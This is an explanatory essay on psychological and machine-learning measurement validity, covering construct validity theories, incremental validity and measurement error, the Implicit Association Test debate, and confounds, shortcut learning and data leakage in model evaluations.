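1. Different measures of the same trait must correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. These correlations must be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods one uses.

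The objective measure of effort correlates more highly with peers' ratings of intelligence (0.46) than with their ratings of effort (0.40). The peers' two ratings also correlate 0.66 with each other, which suggests that a general impression of each person affected both. A researcher who saw only the correlations between measures of the same trait (0.46 and 0.40) would miss both problems and might be satisfied. Checking for a consistent pattern would take at least three traits, since two traits have only one relation between them.

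The George Washington Social Intelligence Test did even worse. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared its subtests with those of a test of mental alertness, and Campbell and Fiske later arranged six of the subtests in a matrix. The three social subtests covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states. Their correlations with one another averaged only 0.28, while their nine correlations with the mental-alertness subtests averaged 0.36. The humour subtest, for example, correlated 0.48 with comprehension and 0.40 with vocabulary. These results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate attribute. The test might still have predicted job performance, but an employer using it could have mistaken verbal ability for social skill.

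Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the researcher's aim. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the same correlations to ask whether memory, comprehension and vocabulary were distinct abilities, treating social and abstract content as the two methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity, but memory did not. Similarly, a company measuring care would treat a rater's habitual speed as a nuisance, while someone studying work pace would treat it as the construct.

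Discriminant evidence is always incomplete because researchers can compare a measure only with alternatives they have thought of. A matrix for the deliberation score would also require a second way to measure care.

Many psychologists have not adopted these methods. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack (2021) argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. One of his examples uses ratings of children's attention problems by mothers, fathers and teachers. Two adults' ratings correlated 0.42 on average when both rated the same item, such as whether the child listens, and 0.40 when one rated listening and the other rated being organised. So the adults agreed to some extent about which children had problems, but their ratings hardly distinguished one symptom from the other.

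### What later theories imply about a predictive gain

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argues that a correlation with a criterion can contribute to the case for validity if it makes theoretical sense, but is not enough to establish it. His two main threats to validity, also named in the 2014 *Standards*, are that a measure may miss part of the construct or may pick up something irrelevant. A test of subject knowledge picks up something irrelevant if it demands so much reading that poor readers get scores that are too low. But Messick points out that if the test is used only to predict a criterion that also requires reading, the effect of reading skill on the scores counts as relevant and valid.

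Contamination can improve prediction while making the interpretation worse. For instance, if the deliberation score partly reflects reading skill, that part may add to the company's predictive gain.

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Michael Kane (2013) recommends setting out the inferences and assumptions that lead from people's responses to the final claim, then judging whether each is plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. To treat logged time as a measure of care, the company would have to argue that logged time is mostly time spent on the comparison, that raters spend this time thinking, and that longer thinking is more careful thinking. A relation between logged time and choices does not establish any of these. Kane adds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it. Even if the score did measure care, the company would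 need a separate argument for giving slow raters more weight, including an assessment of the consequences.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a stricter and simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. For the deliberation score, differences in careful thought would have to cause differences in response time. The predictive gain instead measures how response time relates to choice. The gain would be the same if age explained both, as in World B.

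The requirement that the attribute exists is also hard to meet. Some raters may check every fact and ignore the tone, while others do the reverse. If these habits are largely unrelated, there may be no single quantity called careful thought for the score to measure. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how the attribute produces the scores, not how it relates to other attributes. The company would therefore need to find out what raters do during the extra time. Cronbach and Meehl would welcome that evidence too, but they would also accept a well-supported pattern of correlations. Under the causal definition, such a pattern is not what makes a test valid.

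### Networks for tests of language models

Developers of language models now publish test scores under names such as "reasoning" and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that developers should first explain how the capability relates to specific tasks and to other capabilities. Freiesleben considers the causal definition hard to apply because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and because research on models' internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrow behaviours. Messick's and Kane's approaches avoid this difficulty but offer little help in deciding what reasoning is.

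Freiesleben's example of a network is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which groups narrow tasks under broader abilities and relates these to a general factor. Under this theory, reasoning should correlate with working memory. If a model scores extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, either the tests or the network needs revision. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

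One objection is that no agreed theory exists for building such a network. Freiesleben concedes that building it is the main challenge, and that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes human cognition and may not transfer to language models. Borsboom and colleagues doubted that networks could define most psychological terms even for people, and Freiesleben quotes their objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size".

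Freiesleben replies that it is much easier to give many tests to the same language model than to the same person, which would allow richer networks, and that starting from a human theory keeps words such as "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning. But more testing addresses a shortage of data more than a shortage of theory, since more correlations do not by themselves establish which ones should be high. Keeping words close to their ordinary meaning is a good reason to start with the human theory, but it is not evidence that the theory fits language models.

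The company studies human raters, so it does not have to apply a theory about people to machines. It still has no agreed account of what response times mean, since a slow choice may reflect either care or options the rater found nearly equal.

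## Does beating existing measures show that a new test captures something new?

The deliberation score improves on a model that already receives the prompt and both answers. Psychologists often use the same kind of result to argue that a new test measures something older tests miss. They show that it predicts grades, job performance or votes even after they control for the older tests. But random error in the older tests can produce this result even when there is nothing new to measure.

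### What incremental validity was meant for

Sechrest proposed incremental validity with practical testing in mind. According to Hunsley and Meyer, he argued that a test intended for schools, clinics or hiring should improve on predictions from information that people in those settings collect anyway. At a minimum, it should improve on predictions from a short case history, basic biographical facts and a brief interview, and preferably also on those from simpler and cheaper tests.

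Used in this way, incremental validity doesn't require a theory of what the test measures. Hunsley and Meyer cite Schmidt and Hunter's review of hiring research, in which tests of general mental ability correlated 0.51 with job performance. Adding a work sample, in which applicants do part of the job, raised the combined correlation to 0.63. Schmidt and Hunter equated this 24% increase with a 24% increase in the practical value of the selection procedure, a claim that one reviewer of Hunsley and Meyer's article considered controversial. An employer who finds better welders this way doesn't need to know whether the work sample measures skill, experience or motivation. Likewise, a clinician would have good reason to use a test that nobody understood if it helped predict more suicide attempts.

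This defence is sound while conditions stay the same. Jerry Wiggins, who wrote a 1973 textbook on personality assessment, warned that a test's incremental validity in one setting may not carry over to another where the outcome is much rarer or more common. Other changes can matter too, and an employer who doesn't know why a test works can't tell in advance which ones. If the work sample mostly picks out people who have used a particular machine, it will lose much of its value when the factory replaces that machine. Developers also change the conditions when they train a chatbot to raise a score.

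Other researchers use incremental validity to argue about what tests measure, not just to improve forecasts. In one of Hunsley and Meyer's examples, Scott Lilienfeld compared the MMPI's Pd scale, on which careless hunters and professional actors had scored high, with a newer MMPI scale of antisocial practices. His criteria were several general measures of psychopathy and antisocial behaviour. The newer scale added predictive power to Pd for most of the criteria, and Pd added predictive power to the newer scale for several. Lilienfeld concluded that the two scales measured different facets of psychopathy. That may be true, but two scales can also add to each other's predictive power if they measure exactly the same thing with some error.

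### Two noisy tests of one construct

Let T be a construct with a variance of 1 that correlates ρ with an outcome. Two tests measure it equally well:

X₁ = √α × T + √(1 − α) × E₁

X₂ = √α × T + √(1 − α) × E₂

E₁ and E₂ are random errors, also with a variance of 1, unrelated to each other, to T or to the outcome. Each test has reliability α, because a share α of its variance comes from T. Each test's correlation with the outcome is ρ√α, so it alone explains a share ρ²α of the outcome's variance.

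Since the tests are equally good, the best prediction from both uses their average. The errors partly cancel, and the reliability of the average is 2α/(1 + α), a result known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Together the tests therefore explain ρ² × 2α/(1 + α) of the variation. The gain from adding the second test is:

ρ² × 2α/(1 + α) − ρ²α = ρ²α(1 − α)/(1 + α)

With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, adding the second test raises the explained variation from 0.150 to 0.1875. A perfect measure of the construct would reach 0.25. The second test would be useful to a forecaster, but so would giving the first test again, if people's errors were independent of those they made the first time. The gain is zero only if the tests are pure noise, the tests are perfectly reliable, or the construct has no relation to the outcome. It is largest when the reliability is about 0.41.

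A more reliable new test can add even more predictive power. If the existing test has a reliability of 0.4 and the new one 0.8, adding the new test more than doubles the explained variation, from 0.10 to 0.206, even though both measure the same construct.

Sechrest had already pointed out that a measure may improve prediction simply because it is more reliable. According to Hunsley and Meyer, he suggested correcting correlations for *attenuation*, the weakening that random error causes, which is done by dividing the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the example with two equally reliable tests, the corrected correlation is 0.6/√(0.6 × 0.6) = 1, so the tests differ only in their errors, even though their uncorrected correlation of 0.6 seems to leave plenty of room for a second construct.

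### Why controlling for a confound often fails

Measurement error also undermines attempts to rule out a confound by adding it to the model. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) adapt a textbook example. More people die in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather increases both. In their simulation of 120 summer days, ice cream sales and pool deaths correlated 0.49. The correlation fell to −0.02 when they controlled for the recorded temperature.

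They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, on a seven-point scale with a reliability of 0.40. This is fairly typical of a single questionnaire item; six such items together would reach the conventionally acceptable 0.8. Controlling for these ratings reduced the correlation between sales and deaths only to 0.33. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, a spurious correlation remained statistically significant in 92% of runs. Two days with the same rating can differ in temperature, and ice cream sales help to show which was hotter. Someone who had only the ratings could therefore forecast deaths better by adding the sales figures, but would be wrong to conclude that ice cream caused the deaths.

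Westfall and Yarkoni also calculated how often researchers would wrongly conclude that a new predictor adds something when a confound fully explains the predictor's relation to the outcome. The rate should be 5%. In each row of the table, the confound has the same true correlation with the predictor as with the outcome, and the measures of the predictor and the confound are equally reliable.

| Sample size | True correlations | False positives at reliability 0.4 | False positives at reliability 0.8 |
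|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

(The rate in the ice cream simulation is much higher than in the row for 120 people partly because temperature has stronger effects there. To produce a correlation of 0.49 by itself, it needs correlations of about 0.7 with both sales and deaths.)

The false-positive rate is highest in the last row, even though its correlations are the weakest. A larger sample reduces the random error in an estimate but leaves the bias unchanged. With true correlations of 0.2 and reliabilities of 0.4, the imperfect control leaves a correlation of about 0.015 between the predictor and the outcome. In a sample of 300, the standard error is about 0.058, so researchers would rarely notice it. With 30,000 people, the standard error falls to about 0.006, so the correlation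 is usually significant.

Looking at the size of the effect instead of its significance does not help either. In another of their calculations, the predictor's true correlation with the outcome was 0.01 after controlling for a strong confound, but the average estimate was 0.22 with reliabilities of 0.4 and samples of 100 people.

The company might try to rule out prompt difficulty by asking raters how hard each comparison was and giving their answers to the model. Answers to a single question would probably be quite unreliable. If the deliberation score still lowered the loss, careful thought might be the reason, but response times might also contain information about difficulty that the ratings missed.

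Lilienfeld's reasoning that two measures must be distinct because each adds predictive power to the other has a similar weakness. Two tests of the same construct can also each appear to add to the other. Westfall and Yarkoni find that this happens more than 65% of the time in samples of 300 people when each test has a reliability of 0.8 and the construct correlates 0.5 with the outcome.

Claims of incremental validity are very common. Organisational psychologists, for example, recommend measures of emotional intelligence because these measures improve predictions of job performance beyond what personality and ability tests achieve. Westfall and Yarkoni think many such claims, perhaps most, lack adequate evidence. A real contribution and a spurious one can look the same in an ordinary regression, so they do not say the claims are false.

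### Modelling the measurement error

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend *structural equation models*, which represent each construct as an unobserved variable. The researcher chooses several observed indicators of the construct, such as the items of a questionnaire, and assumes that the construct accounts for what they have in common. The model uses disagreement among the indicators to estimate their measurement error, then estimates how the construct itself relates to the outcome. In the ice cream example, several people could rate the heat each day, and their disagreements would show roughly how much error a single rating contains.

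Researchers who have only one indicator must assume a value for its reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of values to see where the conclusion changes.

These models need larger samples. Suppose a predictor has a true correlation of 0.2 with an outcome beyond a confound that is strongly related to both. To have an 80% chance of detecting this contribution, a researcher needs about 200 people if she measures the confound perfectly, 400 if her measure has a reliability of 0.8, and 2,300 if its reliability is 0.4. If the true correlation is 0.1, the first two figures rise to about 800 and 1,600, and the last to tens of thousands. With a noisy measure, the researcher can't easily tell how much of the confound remains, and the standard errors in a structural equation model grow to reflect this. In ordinary regression, a noisier control usually makes a significant result easier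 to get.

The results also depend on the assumption that the indicators share nothing except the construct. If everyone who rates the heat works in the same air-conditioned office, they may all underrate the hottest days, and the model's estimate of the temperature will include their shared error. Reliability can be high despite such systematic error.

### Honesty as a sixth personality trait

Psychologists commonly describe personality using the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A rival model, HEXACO, adds a sixth, honesty–humility, and defines agreeableness and neuroticism somewhat differently. Westfall and Yarkoni compared the two models using data from 604 adults who had completed questionnaires for both. These adults had also reported how often they did each of 400 things, such as playing chess, borrowing money or yelling at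 a stranger. Earlier researchers had grouped the 400 items into 60 kinds of behaviour.

Extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are supposed to be essentially the same traits in both models, so neither questionnaire's version should add predictive power beyond the other's. Both versions seemed to contribute separately to predicting many of the behaviours in ordinary regressions, but they almost never did in structural equation models.

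Honesty–humility did better, improving on the Big Five in predicting some of the behaviours, and the structural equation models gave roughly the same results as ordinary regression. But the evidence for a particular behaviour could still be weak. When Westfall and Yarkoni treated each trait score as a single indicator, honesty–humility added significantly to the prediction of illegal drug use only if they assumed reliabilities of at least 0.78, which is higher than the average of 0.74 they estimated from the questionnaire items.

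These results suggest that the honesty–humility questions contain information that the Big Five questions miss, which makes a sixth trait more plausible. But the participants reported both their traits and their behaviour. People who readily admit to unflattering things might score low on honesty and humility and also report more drug use, even if they were more honest than everyone else. The structural equation models would not remove this effect, because such candour would influence answers to all the items.

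### The Implicit Association Test

Psychologists introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998 to measure associations that people may be unable or unwilling to report. In the race version, people sort faces and words as quickly as they can using two keys. In some rounds, white faces share a key with positive words and Black faces with negative words. Other rounds reverse the pairings. Researchers interpret faster sorting in the first kind of round as an automatic preference for white people.

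In 2009 Anthony Greenwald, one of the test's creators, and three colleagues combined the results of 122 studies. On race, IAT scores correlated 0.24 on average with behaviour and other outcomes, while self-reported attitudes correlated only about 0.12. They concluded that the IAT had relatively high incremental validity on socially sensitive topics. (In seven of the nine areas they examined, including politics and consumer preferences, self-reports predicted better.)

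Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, re-examined the research on race and ethnicity. They added results that the earlier review had missed, corrected errors in its coding and counted each result separately instead of using one average per study. The IAT's average correlation with the outcomes fell to 0.15 for race and 0.12 for ethnicity. The correlations for self-reports were 0.10 and 0.15. Brain scans had raised the earlier IAT figures, because IAT scores correlated 0.42 with brain activity, which Oswald and colleagues do not regard as discrimination. The IAT's correlation with subtle behaviour such as body posture was only 0.07, although theories of implicit bias suggest a clear effect there.

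In these studies, the IAT and self-reports on race correlated at only 0.14. Based on these averages, the IAT explains about 1.9% of the variation in outcomes beyond self-reports. The same calculation gives about 5% with the correlations from 2009. The self-reports may also have been poor controls. Oswald and colleagues note that two earlier reviews had found correlations of about 0.25 between self-reported prejudice and behaviour, twice the correlation in the IAT studies. The IAT would not have outperformed self-reports that predicted behaviour that well.

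Greenwald (2015) replied that effects of this size can still matter to society, for example if they repeatedly affect the same people. This reasonably answers the complaint that the effects are small, but it does little to show that the IAT captures a separate kind of attitude, because a small effect can matter whatever the test measures.

Some studies may have no gain to explain. In research on the 2008 US presidential election, Greenwald and colleagues reported that the IAT and another implicit measure together explained an additional 0.6% of the variation in voting intentions, with a p-value of 0.05. Ulrich Schimmack, a critic of psychological measurement, later obtained the raw data from Greenwald. In *The Implicit Association Test* (2019), he reports that he could not recreate the original sample of 1,057 people, and that neither measure added significant predictive power in the sample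 of 1,035 he obtained. *No Incremental Predictive Validity of Implicit Attitude Measures* (2019), published on his blog Replication Index, reached the same conclusion using a structural equation model with several measures of each kind.

The results can depend heavily on how one builds such a model. Two defenders of the test, Vianello and Bar-Anan, responded to Schimmack with their own model of data on political orientation. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, reproduced their model and compared it with his. In the defenders' model, implicit orientation predicted past voting with a coefficient of 0.66 and explicit orientation with only 0.10. In Schimmack's model of the same data, the coefficients were 0.11 and 0.71. He argues that his model is simpler and fits better, which is a good reason to prefer it. But implicit and explicit orientation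 correlated 0.9, so only 19% of the variation in either is independent of the other (1 − 0.9²). With so little independent variation, a change in the model's assumptions can shift most of the predictive power from one to the other.

If implicit attitudes are distinct, two implicit tests should agree with each other better than either agrees with self-reports. Schimmack finds no sign of this in the defenders' data. On race, the IAT correlated 0.31 with self-ratings but only 0.24 with evaluative priming, another test based on reaction times. Priming scores are noisy, though, so the 0.24 understates how closely the two tests agree. Using separate data, *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) estimates reliabilities on race of 0.55 for priming and 0.81 for the IAT. Correcting for these raises the IAT's correlation with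 priming to about 0.36 and its correlation with self-ratings to at least 0.34, or higher if the self-ratings also contain error. On these rough figures, the IAT agrees about as well with self-ratings as with priming, which does not support a distinct implicit attitude.

Axt and colleagues provide better evidence that the IAT adds something to self-reports. They tested more than 120,000 volunteers on ten topics and 250 outcomes, using structural equation models. The IAT added significantly to self-reports for 34.8% of the outcomes, compared with about 5% expected by chance. *Re-assessing the incremental predictive validity of Implicit Association Tests* had warned that earlier claims relied on ordinary regression, which can greatly inflate false positives. In Axt and colleagues' data, however, ordinary regression and the structural equation model led to the same conclusion for 93.6% of the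 outcomes, probably because the IAT correlated only 0.20 with self-reports on average, which left little overlap to be misattributed. The random error that Westfall and Yarkoni worried about therefore can't explain most of these gains. The gains were small, though, with an average coefficient of 0.064, and all the outcomes were self-reports, such as support for a policy, rather than observed discrimination.

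Axt and colleagues also tried a version of the IAT that includes only one social group, such as Black people, instead of two. It improved prediction beyond self-reports for 63.6% of the outcomes. If both versions measured the same implicit attitude, they should improve prediction for many of the same outcomes. Both versions gave the same result, gain or no gain, for 55.2% of the outcomes, compared with about 46% expected by chance given their success rates. Some disagreement is natural, since attitudes to one group differ from a preference between two, and different people took each test. Even so, such weak agreement casts doubt on the idea that a single implicit attitude explains the gains.

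In the structural equation models, whatever the four quarters of an IAT had in common counted as the implicit attitude. But the quarters may also share other things, such as how easily a person switches between sorting rules, just as the heat ratings from the air-conditioned office did. *On the predictive power of implicit measures* (Feraco, 2025), a commentary on later work by Axt and colleagues, considers a self-report and a reaction-time task that both measure a single attitude. The formula for two noisy tests applies here even after a perfect correction for random error. Suppose 80% of the remaining variation in each measure reflects the shared attitude and the rest is specific to its format. With 0.8 in place of α and ρ = 0.5, the second measure explains an additional 2.2% of the variation in the outcome. By Schimmack's reading, a 2019 meta-analysis that the test's defenders cite implies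 that a perfectly reliable IAT would add about 2%, a gain that doesn't require a second attitude.

Some defenders have replied that the IAT can be useful even if it measures the same attitudes as self-reports. This is the practical defence again, and Sechrest's demand that a test improve on cheaper ones applies to it. Suicide prevention is probably the best case for the IAT, since even a small improvement could save lives. Schimmack found eight studies, with fewer than 1,000 participants in total, of whether IATs about death or suicide improve predictions of suicide attempts over the following three to six months. Five reported a significant improvement, but he estimates that studies like these had on average only a 42% chance of a significant result, so he suspects that some unsuccessful studies went unpublished. A clinician could use the test without knowing what it measures, but would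 need better evidence than this that it improves predictions.

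## How do confounds and leaked information lower prediction loss?

Like measurement error, confounds and leaks can let a signal improve prediction without measuring its construct. A confound links the signal to the criterion, and a leak puts information about the criterion into the signal. Both have produced impressive machine learning results that shrank or vanished once researchers worked out where the predictions came from.

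The difference is easier to see in a *causal diagram*, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, calls the pattern a *fork* when arrows run from one variable to two others. If intelligence affects both education and income, for example, education and income will correlate even if neither affects the other. A confound is the variable where both arrows begin. In the company's data, the confound might be prompt difficulty, with one arrow to response time and another to the rater's choice.

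The company's explanation is also a fork, in which careful thought affects both the response time and the choice. Like Worlds A and B, its diagram and the confound's differ only in the name of the common cause. In the simplest case of leakage, the choice affects the recorded time.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. They give the example of rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, although rats have crude colour vision at best. This apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

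Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

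Developers normally test a model on data they held out at random before training. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples. But the held-out pictures of stars and moons have the same layout as the training pictures, so a model can pass the test by using position, shape or the number of white pixels, which is lower for moons because they are smaller. Geirhos and colleagues point out that no test of this kind can distinguish the three rules. Distinguishing them requires pictures for which the rules give different answers, such as a star at the top left.

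The company's test has the same weakness. Its unseen comparisons come from the same prompts, raters and clock as the training data, so they share any confounds in that data.

### Chest X-rays that revealed the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well neural networks detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

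A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The first AUC was probably high mainly because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861.

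The network could easily have used such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because on average almost three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

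The combined AUC of 0.931 was also higher than the network's AUC within either hospital (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH). Knowing the hospital does not help rank patients who all attend the same one.

Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation on sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from these hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they strengthened the confound by raising the rate at Mount Sinai to 9.9% and cutting it to 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on patients from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

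The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had X-rays showing pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana than the networks trained on only one of them (0.725 and 0.756), so it had learned something about pneumonia, but the confound inflated the estimate of how much.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several teams announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took these from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. Every systematic difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks of this kind using 408 images of infected patients, many cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 NIH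 X-rays of uninfected patients. They also built a second dataset from two collections in the same region of Spain.

Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. Simpler networks also did worse on the other dataset. So did networks tested only on infected patients whose X-rays showed signs of the disease according to a radiologist, which makes it unlikely that the other dataset was merely harder.

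DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to find out what the networks were using. In one test, they swapped the left–right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray. For the uninfected patient, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to roughly even, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is better evidence of what the network was using than the drop in AUC, because only the marker changed.

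A test at a new hospital can also miss a confound if the confound is present there too. DeGrave and colleagues note that infection rates may differ between men and women, and that a network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. That is a rough estimate, since one can't divide an AUC exactly between causes, but the networks had clearly learned much less about COVID-19 than an AUC of 0.99 suggests.

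Later results were more modest. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of patients from a single institution. Its network had an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the first set and 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer period. The drop may have causes other than a shortcut, such as changes in the disease or in who came for an X-ray.

### Tests that models can pass with half the input

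Confounds can also come from the people who write a test. In a *natural language inference* task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To build large datasets, researchers gave crowd workers a first sentence and asked them to write a second sentence of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the sentences the workers had written. It was right about 67% of the time on the SNLI dataset and about 53% on MultiNLI. Always giving the most common answer would have been right about 35% of the time.

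The workers had used predictable tricks to save effort. To contradict a sentence, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never". To write something that might or might not be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made these sentences longer. Many of the photos SNLI's sentences describe show dogs, so "cat" became a sign of contradiction. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study of ten such datasets. On six of them, models that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most common answer.

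Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best full model they tried scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Because 72.7% is well above chance, the model did more than spot tell-tale words. That score may even understate the model's ability, because the usual clues tend to suggest the wrong answer in this group. Deleting the easy questions is a poor remedy for the same reason. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, the word becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction.

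Current models still take shortcuts of this sort. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on questions about images, with and without the images. For every model and test, the score without images was larger than the improvement from adding them. Part of any multiple-choice score is lucky guessing, so this comparison alone exaggerates the problem. Stronger evidence comes from a small text-only model, trained on questions and answers without their images, which beat all the leading models and human radiologists on held-out questions about chest X-rays. The wording of the training questions must have contained enough clues to make this possible, and the held-out questions shared those clues.

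In *MedQA-MM* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues searched six sets of medical questions for such clues and selected 1,000 questions with fewer of them. Accuracy fell to 5.21% without the images and to 12.33% with only the answer options. Both figures are below chance for questions with up to eight options, so the selection may have left questions whose clues point to wrong answers, as in Gururangan and colleagues' harder group. Refusals can also push a score below chance. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-4o often declined to answer questions whose images had been removed, so it scored 3.4%, while other models stayed well above the 20% expected from guessing.

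*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines how models reached their correct answers on reasoning tests. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root and tried nearby primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the number theory the problem was meant to test. By their count, between 8.2% and 44.1% of leading models' correct answers came from shortcuts, and the rate was higher on harder problems.

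The automatic judge makes many mistakes. It caught only 61% of the shortcuts in solutions that experts had labelled, and the published rates imply that experts had accepted about a third of the solutions it flagged. Whether trying nearby primes counts as a shortcut also depends on what one wants to measure. It is a good way to find the primes, but a correct answer found that way is weak evidence of skill at number theory.

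### When a control variable creates the gain

Rohrer warns that controlling for everything the company has recorded can introduce bias as well as remove it. The added bias comes from controlling for a *collider*, a variable that two others both affect. Suppose rigour and originality are unrelated among scientific studies, but both make a study more likely to be published. They will then be negatively correlated among published studies, because a study that lacked one usually needed the other to be published.

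Conditioning on a collider can make a signal improve prediction even when it has no predictive value on its own. Suppose slow and quick raters both choose the more accurate answer 60% of the time, so the deliberation score alone doesn't help predict their choices. A supervisor looking for careless work flags half the comparisons in which a quick rater chose the less accurate answer, which is 20 out of 100 slow and 100 quick comparisons. The company gives these flags to its model as a control for the quality of the work. Among the unflagged comparisons, slow raters chose the more accurate answer in 60 out of 100 and quick raters in 60 out of 80. An ideal predictor that already has the flags gains 0.011 nats from the deliberation score, about half the gain in Worlds A and B. The company would create the same false pattern by deleting the flagged comparisons.

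Controls can also hide a real effect. Suppose careful raters find the accurate answer by looking up more facts. If the model already includes the number of facts each rater looked up, a good measure of care may add nothing to its predictions. Rohrer's rule of thumb is not to control for variables that the supposed cause affects. This rule allows controls for prompt difficulty and answer length, which are fixed before the rater starts to think, but not for flags and look-ups, which the rater's care can affect.

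Even the right control removes only part of a confound if the control contains random error, as the heat ratings did. Yu, Zoh and colleagues point out in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (2024) that sorting a continuous quantity into a few categories also adds error. If the company sorts answers into short, medium and long, response times will still vary with length within each category. Yu and colleagues add that including a control can increase the bias when its errors are related to other variables in the model.

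### Leakage

Zech and colleagues mention a different sort of confound, in which the diagnosis leads to the feature that predicts it. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network meant to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect tubes. It could do well at every hospital and still be useless in an emergency department, where patients do not yet have a tube.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage broadly as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how researchers collect, sample or prepare their data. They distinguish eight types in three groups. The examples in the last column apply these types to the company.

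| Group | Type | Example with the deliberation score |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not separate | No test set | The company reports the loss on its training data |
| | Joint preparation | It estimates missing response times from the training and test data together |
| | Joint selection of inputs | It tries twenty versions of the score and keeps the one that does best on the test data |
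| | Duplicates | The same comparison appears in both sets |
| The model has an illegitimate input | No subtypes | The recorded time depends on which answer the rater chose |
| The test data do not match the claim | Temporal leakage | The company trains on June's comparisons and tests on May's |
| | Related samples | The same raters appear in both sets, but the claim is about new raters |
| | Sampling bias | The company tests only on comparisons that raters found easy |

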